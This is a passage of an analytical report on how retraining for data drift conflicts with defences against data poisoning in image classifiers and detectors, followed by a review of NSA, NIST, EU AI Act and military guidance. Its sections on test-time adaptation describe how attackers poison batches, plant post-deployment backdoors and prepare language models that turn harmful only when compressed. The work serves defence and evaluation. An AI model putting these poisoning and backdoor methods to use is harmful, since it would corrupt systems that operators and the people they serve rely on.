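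## Do retraining and poisoning defences work against each other?

If a test shows that the launcher finder misses launchers in snow, the usual fix is to retrain it on recent pictures, which people have had the least time to check. Many poisoning filters flag unfamiliar data as suspicious, so they tend to remove the pictures the model needs to learn from. Defences based on where data came from conflict with retraining much less, and mostly slow it down.

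People are most tempted to skip checks where drift is fast. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a way to keep malware detectors up to date with pseudo-labels, which are the current model's own answers on new files, treated as correct. The paper reports consistent improvements in detection. But with pseudo-labels alone, a stranger's file can change the model before anyone has looked at the file.

### A filter that removes the wrong images

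In an invented example, the launcher finder's developers receive 10,000 new images, of which 300 show a vehicle type that isn't in the archive. Another 10 come from an opponent who wants the model to miss the launcher at one base and has made its images resemble old data. The developers average the features of the archive images, measure how far each new image is from that average, and drop the 500 farthest.

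| | Received | Typical distance from the old average | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 9,690 | 8 | 200 | 9,490 |
| New vehicle type | 300 | 15 | 300 | 0 |
| Poisoned images | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The filter removed only clean images. The retrained model learns nothing about the new vehicle, and the poisoned share rises slightly, from 0.100% to 0.105%, so the developers would have done better without the filter.

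Removing 5% of the data is not unusual. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for pictures paired with text, did so in one test and lost 4.7% of the clean examples. Such a loss does little harm if the lost examples are much like the ones that remain, but here they were the only pictures of the new vehicle.

Poison that resembles old data may be realistic, since Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that attacks on chosen inputs leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. But hiding can weaken an attack. *TraceGuard* reports that two attacks, after their poisoned images were altered to get past the filter, succeeded less than 10% of the time even with no filter in place. A third attack became harder to detect and stayed effective. The example above is therefore an unfavourable case for the filter, and cruder poison might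 well have been among the 500 images it dropped.

The developers could keep unfamiliar images that form a tight group, since 300 similar pictures probably show something real, but an attacker can also supply a tight group.

### Poisoned streams that imitate drift

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways to poison a data stream. An attacker can insert single corrupted examples, such as files with flipped labels, which a filter for noise or outliers may catch at low rates. An attacker can also insert a false concept, a set of examples that are consistent with one another and look like a real new pattern. Outlier filters miss false concepts, which Korycki and Krawczyk argue do more harm than single corrupted examples.

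An attacker can use a false concept to set off a drift detector such as EDDM and get the operator to replace a working model with one trained on a batch full of poisoned examples. If real drift is under way, false examples that contradict it can slow or cancel the model's adaptation.

Refusing to adapt doesn't work either. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that a learner can't learn anything new if it treats every new distribution as corrupted, and that an example that would have been false last year may be correct now.

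They tested drift detectors on 12 data streams of one million to almost ten million examples, including network intrusions and botnet traffic. In one experiment they flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples. At 5% and 10%, accuracy dropped but remained acceptable. At higher rates the five standard detectors began to fail, and in many cases the classifier came close to random guessing. Their own detector, a small neural network that limits the influence of extreme examples, had no sharp drop on any stream, even at 25%.

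This is encouraging, but the attacks were simple. The researchers flipped labels at random, while a real attacker would choose which ones to flip. They also didn't design any poison to beat the new detector. The approach assumes that attacks are occasional and small while real drift keeps growing, but a patient attacker could make poison grow in the same way.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual real-world example of a system that users corrupted after release. Hershkovitz reasonably cites it as showing that real-time interaction with users can quickly redirect a model's behaviour, but we can't identify the mechanism from the changed behaviour alone. A chatbot may repeat an insult because a user told it to, because earlier messages are still in its input, or because it has trained on those messages. Only training on the messages is data poisoning. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile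 users will turn up quickly, but we can learn little from it about how poisoned data changes a model's parameters.

### Models that adapt to each batch

Test-time adaptation leaves almost no time for vetting. The model updates itself on a batch of unlabelled inputs and then classifies that same batch. One common method changes how the network rescales its internal features. Many image networks replace each feature value z with

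z′ = (z − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose a duller sensor lowers z by the same amount in every picture. If the network takes μ and σ from the current batch instead, the subtraction cancels the change. Other methods, such as TENT, also adjust a few parameters so that the model's answers become more confident.

But the answer for one picture now depends on the others in the batch. Suppose a feature averages 0 over 190 honest pictures and has a value of 4 in each of ten malicious ones. The batch mean becomes 0.2, so the network subtracts 0.2 from that feature in every honest picture. An attacker can combine many such small shifts to change the answer for one honest picture.

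Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that this attack works. They put ten malicious pictures in each batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with simulated damage such as noise and fog. With all six adaptation methods they tried, at least 92.8% of attempts made the model give another, unaltered picture the wrong label they had chosen. On CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent set of small pictures, ten malicious pictures succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and it took 40 to succeed more than 80% of the time.

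They also tried hiding the attack inside a natural-looking shift. They used batches of 200 pictures with simulated snow and optimised the snow in 20 of them for the attack, so an operator checking a batch would have seen only snowy pictures. The attack succeeded in 64% to 68% of attempts.

The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current parameters and could see everyone else's pictures, as a malicious insider might. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, assumed an outsider who knows only the original model and sees only their own inputs. The table gives the model's error on other users' pictures from CIFAR-10-C, with poison spread evenly through the stream:

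| Adaptation method | No attack | Worst of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | Not applicable |
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Adaptation more than halved the error when there was no attack. Under attack, TENT did far worse than a model that never adapted, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all their advantage. These two methods average the model's parameters over many updates, which limits the influence of any one batch. Su and colleagues concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed. On ImageNet-C, though, one attack with consecutive poisoned batches raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4%, still below the 82.0% error without adaptation.

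Those attacks aimed to lower accuracy in general. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studied an attacker who wants errors only on pictures that carry a trigger, such as a small patch. The attacker's pictures have to be in the same batch as the triggered ones. Against five common adaptation methods, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and the overall mix of answers stayed close to normal. Discarding uncertain inputs didn't help, because the model was more certain about the attacker's pictures than about benign ones. CoTTA's parameter averaging reduced success to about 13%, but blurring, cropping and flipping the attacker's pictures raised it to about 41%.

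This attack in effect plants a backdoor in a clean model after deployment, so a scan before deployment would find nothing. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, where many devices adapt a common model to their own users. Methods that adapt to each picture separately avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

### When the trusted data gets old

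Many defences compare new data with a reference set that the operator trusts. That set reflects the world at the time it was collected, so the defence gets worse as the world changes. Suppose a filter rejects anything more than 10 units from the reference average, and snowy crops start arriving at a distance of 14. The operator can keep the limit and reject the snowy crops, or raise it to 15 and also let in poisoned data up to that distance. SRI's backdoor detector, which uses 300 reference pictures, would probably have a similar problem, since snow would also change a model's internal activity.

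Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off in their own setting. An attacker can't change the feature averages from the original training data, so they mixed those with the averages from the current batch:

μ = τ · μ_training + (1 − τ) · μ_batch

A larger τ makes attacks harder but lets the model adapt less. On ImageNet-C, the model kept its accuracy on the damaged pictures up to about τ = 0.6 and lost accuracy above that. At 0.6, with an adversarially trained starting model, attacks using 20 malicious pictures succeeded about 20% of the time. The right value presumably depends on how far the new data have shifted, so an operator would have to adjust it as the data change.

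The operator can replace the reference set, but that requires recent data they trust, which they lacked in the first place. They would at least have less data to check. An agency could check 300 new pictures from its own satellite far more thoroughly than 10,000 pictures from many sources.

### A guarantee that the answer won't change

A poisoning certificate doesn't depend on a reference set, but after a shift it can protect a wrong answer. Suppose the picture that got 161 votes for "truck" and 60 for "tank" really shows a new kind of tank that resembles a truck. The certificate for "truck" is still valid even though the answer is wrong.

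The proof covers any 50 insertions, including honest corrections, so adding 50 correctly labelled pictures of the new tank can't fix this answer. If the vehicle belongs to a new class that no model has ever given as an answer, at least 81 models would have to switch from "truck". That would take at least 81 new pictures, because each one reaches only one model. The larger the certified limit, the more pictures with correct labels it takes to change a wrong answer.

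*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) studies models that learn a new task from a few labelled examples, when an attacker can alter up to a set number of them. This setting suits drift better because people can check a few examples by hand. But even with a guarantee that an attacker can't change the answer, the examples may not represent next month's data.

### Holding new data back

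An operator can quarantine new data, storing it for a fixed time before training on it. The delay helps only if new evidence arrives in the meantime, for example if antivirus companies settle on a label for a file or investigators find that a contributor is hostile. Rereading the data alone may achieve little, since the poison that Draganov and colleagues designed got past a judge who knew exactly how the attack worked. They recommend also auditing the trained model and its internal workings.

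A quarantine means the model is always out of date by the length of the quarantine. The hypothetical intrusion detector loses 2 points a month, so a 30-day quarantine would keep it about 2 points below where it would be without one.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures an attack by how early it began and how long it lasted, instead of by the number of poisoned examples, because an attacker can often add examples easily but can't make the attack begin earlier. If the operator quarantines data from the last 30 days, and the dates on the data are genuine, only an attack that began more than 30 days ago can affect the model. This is true by definition, but there seems to be no published trial of how much poison quarantine catches in a working system.

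### Asking people to label a sample

If analysts label 200 of the 10,000 new images, chosen at random, they can expect to see about six pictures of the new vehicle type and will almost certainly see at least one. They have only an 18% chance of drawing any of the 10 poisoned images, and might see nothing wrong with one if they did. Random labelling is therefore useful for discovering drift but unreliable for finding rare poison. The labelling delays retraining by perhaps a day or two.

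Operators often prefer active learning, in which the system picks the examples whose labels would improve it most. *ADAPT* works well with it. But Korycki and Krawczyk warn that attackers can submit examples that look useful and use up the analysts' time, even if the analysts recognise every one as false. If a team can label 200 files a week and 150 of them come from an attacker, only 50 are left for real changes. To take up that much of a random sample, an attacker would have to supply a large share of all the data.

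Analysts could also look at the images the filter rejected. In the example above, 300 of the 500 rejected images show the new vehicle, so they would find it within the first few pictures. Using the filter to sort images for review, instead of deleting them, would remove most of its conflict with retraining, although the filter would still miss the 10 poisoned images.

### Going back to an earlier version

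The NSA guidance advises organisations to sign the original data cryptographically, have each person sign the changes they make, and verify and validate the system again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. An operator who also keeps signed snapshots of the data and the model can undo a bad update.

Suppose investigators discover in week 30 that a contributor began sending poisoned data in week 12. The operator can restore the model from week 11 within minutes, but that model is 19 weeks out of date, and the next round of training would use the poisoned data again. The better repair is to remove the contributor's data from every training snapshot since week 12 and retrain, which may take days or weeks for a large model.

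Rollback doesn't detect attacks, so someone has to find the attack first. The guidance recommends rollback but reports no trial of it. The most similar tested method comes from test-time adaptation, where Su and colleagues list randomly restoring some parameters to their original values among the promising defences. Even a full reset after every batch would not stop Wu and colleagues' attack on feature averages, because it does its damage within a single batch.

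### Comparing the old and new models

Before switching to a retrained model, the operator can test both it and the old model on recent pictures that trusted analysts have labelled. A random set of 500 would include about 15 pictures of the new vehicle type. If the retrained model still got nearly all of them wrong, the developers would learn that their filter had removed the examples the model needed. Labelling the set takes days, but the analysts can do much of it while the model trains.

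Drift researchers routinely score models on later, labelled data, so this is a well-tested way to check whether an update has helped. It is much worse at detecting targeted poison. The poisoned language models in PoisonForge scored almost normally on standard benchmarks, and an error on one base would not show up in 500 random pictures. Xu and colleagues report that they can predict which test inputs are easiest to poison using only information from a clean model. An agency could add those inputs to its test set, along with pictures of the sites it cares about most.

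The agency can also keep running the old model alongside the new one on live pictures after the switch. The 10 poisoned images were meant to hide a launcher in a familiar kind of scene, which the old model handles well, so the old model would probably detect the launcher and the new one would not. An analyst could then check the pictures on which the models disagree, without labels in advance. Running both models doubles the computation but doesn't delay the update. The old model must be clean, and some disagreements will have causes other than poison, since even two copies of a model trained on the same data can differ. In snow, where the new model is supposed to differ from the old one, a disagreement would be weak evidence of poison.

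## What do official guidance and law ask for, and does the evidence support it?

Signed data, poison filters, worst-case tests and fresh validation after each update all appear in official documents, but few of them specify how well a model must perform. The NSA guidance and NIST's taxonomy of attacks are voluntary, and a National Academies report makes recommendations to the US Air Force. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

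### Advice from the security agencies

The NSA wrote its 2025 sheet with two other US agencies, CISA and the FBI, and with cyber-security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is for defence contractors, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others who use AI in daily work. Its most ordinary advice, to hash and sign data, log every change and control who has access, has the firmest support. These measures don't depend on guessing which attack an opponent will use.

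The sheet also asks suppliers of datasets and foundation models (large general models that others adapt) to certify that their products are free of "known compromised data". This covers only poison that someone has already found. A supplier could in good faith certify a fine-tuning set poisoned like the ones in Phantom Transfer, where even a judge with knowledge of the attack missed nearly all the poison.

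For pages crawled from the open web, NSA suggests relying on consensus. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This should stop someone who has bought one lapsed domain. It would be less effective against an influence campaign whose sites all repeat the same story, and it would reject the first pictures of a new launcher, which might be on only one or two sites. NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

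The advice on training contains a similar conflict. The sheet recommends removing anomalies before every training run and also retraining regularly on current data, but it gives no rule for cases where the current data look anomalous. It describes filtering at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and recommends that suppliers publish test results for their filters. Those results would be useful if the tests included poison designed to get past the filter.

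NSA's sheet asks for "multiple, distinct AI models" because poison may reach only some of them, but it doesn't mention giving them separate data. Deep Partition Aggregation does separate the data, so each poisoned example reaches only one model. If five models all train on the launcher finder's 10,000 crops, the training data for all five will include the 100 planted crops, and all five may learn the same false rule.

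The rule that organisations must revalidate a system whenever new data enter the model is sound, although ordinary validation rarely exposes targeted poisoning. Taken literally, the rule would also prohibit most test-time adaptation, because a model that updates itself on every batch would need to be revalidated every few seconds.

The sheet gives worst-case testing much less space. It lists adversarial testing and formal verification among the validation-stage tasks, "when appropriate and possible", but specifies neither a perturbation set nor a pass mark. It lets the interval between drift checks depend on the application, and RAND's shelf-life test would be one way to choose that interval. The sheet distinguishes drift from an attack by whether the change is gradual or abrupt, but this rule is too weak to rely on alone.

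### NIST on the limits of defences

Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious about what defences can do. They say three kinds of defence against altered inputs have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy and require extra computation. Formal verification has a long history in avionics and cryptography, but it is so expensive that people in those fields mainly use it where regulations require it.

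Some of the limits they cite are mathematical. Detecting an altered input is as hard as classifying it correctly. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data, which is the problem TrojAI's teams ran into with natural trojans. So no developer can honestly promise to detect every attack or meet a regulator's demand to do so.

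Vassilev and colleagues also complain that there are few reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often can't be compared. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to report its accuracy and its resistance to attack together, and the MeanSparse scores on RobustBench show why this is needed.

The two real poisoning incidents they list are relevant to retraining because both involved systems that kept learning from material strangers sent in. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, which caused it to misclassify that family. These incidents support the NSA's demand that organisations protect new data as carefully as the original training set, though two cases are too few to show how common such attacks are.

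Developers often compress a model before installing it on a drone or other small device, by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can prepare a language model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once compressed. A team that validates only the full-precision version could therefore miss harmful behaviour in the version it deploys.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

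Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The Act could well cover a hospital's diagnostic model, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exclude the launcher finder.

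These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. That group includes AI for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Six days before the deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed it. The amended *Article 113* now gives these dates:

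| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for law enforcement or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble and the law firm CMS both give late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by 30 April 2025. The standards matter because the Act sets no numbers. The law will presume that a provider who follows an approved standard complies.

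Nolte and colleagues list the questions that the standards would have to settle. One is the meaning of "consistent", which the Act does not define. They suggest that it could mean low variance over time, but a model that is 60% accurate every month would meet that definition, so the standard would also need a minimum score.

The Act also leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one metric than another. For example, when targets became rare, most of the detector's alarms were now false, but a provider who reported only accuracy would have shown a slight improvement.

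The wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues think the reason may be that accidental causes are mostly within the provider's control. That is true of software faults, but providers have much less control over drift. The maker of a tissue classifier, for example, doesn't decide when a hospital buys a new scanner, though it can test on several scanners and warn customers about the ones it hasn't tried.

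Article 15 also has a rule on feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect its later inputs, but the rule applies only to systems that keep learning after deployment. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model that has stopped learning can also affect its later inputs, and argue that the general duty of accuracy may still require the provider to address this.

### Testing for military use

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of an expert committee's report for the US Air Force, comes closest to describing a test for drift. It defines a component as robust if it still meets mission requirements when its environment varies, and it asks testers to vary the weather, background, noise and objects in view. This tells testers what to collect but not how large the changes should be. Their size can determine the result, as it did when Shaya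 changed the viewing angle for his radar networks.

The committee also acknowledges that testers can't try every possible backdoor trigger, so it advises them to plant a simulated backdoor and check whether the system that monitors the model detects it. It recommends this test for attacks meant to lower overall performance. A backdoor that affects three crops in 10,000 would probably not set off such a monitor.

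Its first line of defence is ordinary network security. The committee found that most published attacks need free access to the model, so they are unlikely to work against a well-protected Air Force system. That is reasonable for attacks that need the model's gradients. But the committee adds that attacks developed on an accessible model can work on a protected one, and that camouflage needs no network access. If a contractor built its launcher finder from a public model, the opponent can develop attacks on that public model.

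The committee therefore overstates its case when it writes that "zero trust" security could cover "much, if not all, of the AI attack surface". Zero trust means checking the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, even inside the network. Even if these checks prove that a picture came from the right satellite, the striped tarpaulin in it could still have been put there to fool the model. The committee also suggests separating training data from operational networks, and acknowledges that this makes quick retraining harder.

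The committee also found that defences trained on known attacks are not effective against new ones. Later evidence is more mixed. Adaptive attacks have beaten many published defences, but Madry and colleagues' model, trained on an older attack with the same limit on pixel changes, still withstands AutoAttack on more than two-fifths of CIFAR-10 pictures. The finding seems right for attacks outside the range of changes used in training, but too sweeping for attacks within it. Either way, the committee's recommendation is sensible: the Air Force should fund research on how much such protection reduces performance in operational conditions.

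DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, earlier funded work on defences through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its newer programme, SABER, concentrates on testing and is meant to build a team with the tools and skills to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems. DARPA started it because nobody was known to be assessing deployed military AI for vulnerability to such attacks under operational conditions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*. When DARPA invited proposals in March 2025, the same publication's *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) named poisoned data, physical patches and model theft as the threats.

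DARPA concedes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the results may not carry over to real operations. This agrees with the National Academies' complaint about benchmarks. Laboratory evidence for defences has the same weakness.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the SABER programme to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, and excludes language models. It counts tampering with the computer that runs the model as a valid attack, which a test of the model alone would miss. SABER is not about distribution shift, and DARPA's *SABER* page notes that a significant amount of earlier work had already gone into robustness against it. Still, testers need a run without an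 attack to measure an attack's effect in the field, and that run would show how accurate the model is in field conditions.

### How the demands compare with the evidence

The ratings in the last column are judgements and don't come from the documents.

| Demand | Who makes it | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and sign data | NSA | Someone alters files after signing | Strong, but no help if the data were false from the start |
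| Remove anomalies before training | NSA | Poisoned examples | Mixed: catches crude poison, misses disguised poison, can discard new kinds of object |
| Combine several models | NSA | Poison and drift | Strong against a little poison if each model has separate data, at a cost in accuracy; much weaker for drift |
| Monitor inputs and outputs | NSA | Drift | Moderate: finds changes but is a poor guide to their harm |
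| Retrain on current data | NSA | Drift | Good where new labels are reliable, but it gives poison a way in |
| Validate after every update | NSA | Harmful updates | Good for general losses of accuracy, weak for targeted errors |
| Adversarial testing | NSA | Small hostile changes to inputs | Strong when it finds a failure; a pass proves little, especially about drift |
| Formal verification where possible | NSA | Small hostile changes to inputs | Conclusive within its limits, but practical mainly for small networks |
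| Vary weather, background and noise | National Academies | Drift | Strong for the changes and strengths tested |
| Zero-trust security | National Academies | Intruders who reach the data or model | Plausible, but no protection against camouflage |
| Consistent performance | Article 15 | Drift | Impossible to judge without a stated shift and score |
| Resistance to poisoning and adversarial examples | Article 15 | Attacks | Impossible to judge without a stated limit on the attacker |

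### Naming the change a model must withstand

A robustness requirement is easy to satisfy on paper if it doesn't specify what kind of change the model must withstand. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, has a yes-or-no item for whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A provider could tick it after adding faint noise to 50 pictures. In worst-case tests, the size of the allowed change matters just as much. One small network's robust accuracy fell by about three-quarters when the limit rose from 8 levels to 32, though the accuracy at either limit is a valid measure of its robustness.

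A hospital buying a tissue classifier could write much more definite requirements into its contract. It might ask for 90% accuracy on 500 newly labelled images from each of three hospitals that supplied no training data, with the test repeated every quarter. It might also ask for 60% accuracy when an independent team uses an attack built for this model to change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. For poisoning, it could state how many false training examples the model must tolerate and whether the supplier must prove this or only test it. These numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on how harmful a mistake would be. With 500 images, a measured 90% would mean a true accuracy between about 87% and 93%, so the contract should also state how much uncertainty the hospital accepts.

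The drawback of a precise requirement is that developers can train for it. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on blurred pictures did little better on new photographs, so a supplier might pass a published blur test without making a better model. The hospital can reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of change it will test, keeping the test images secret, and collecting new ones each quarter.
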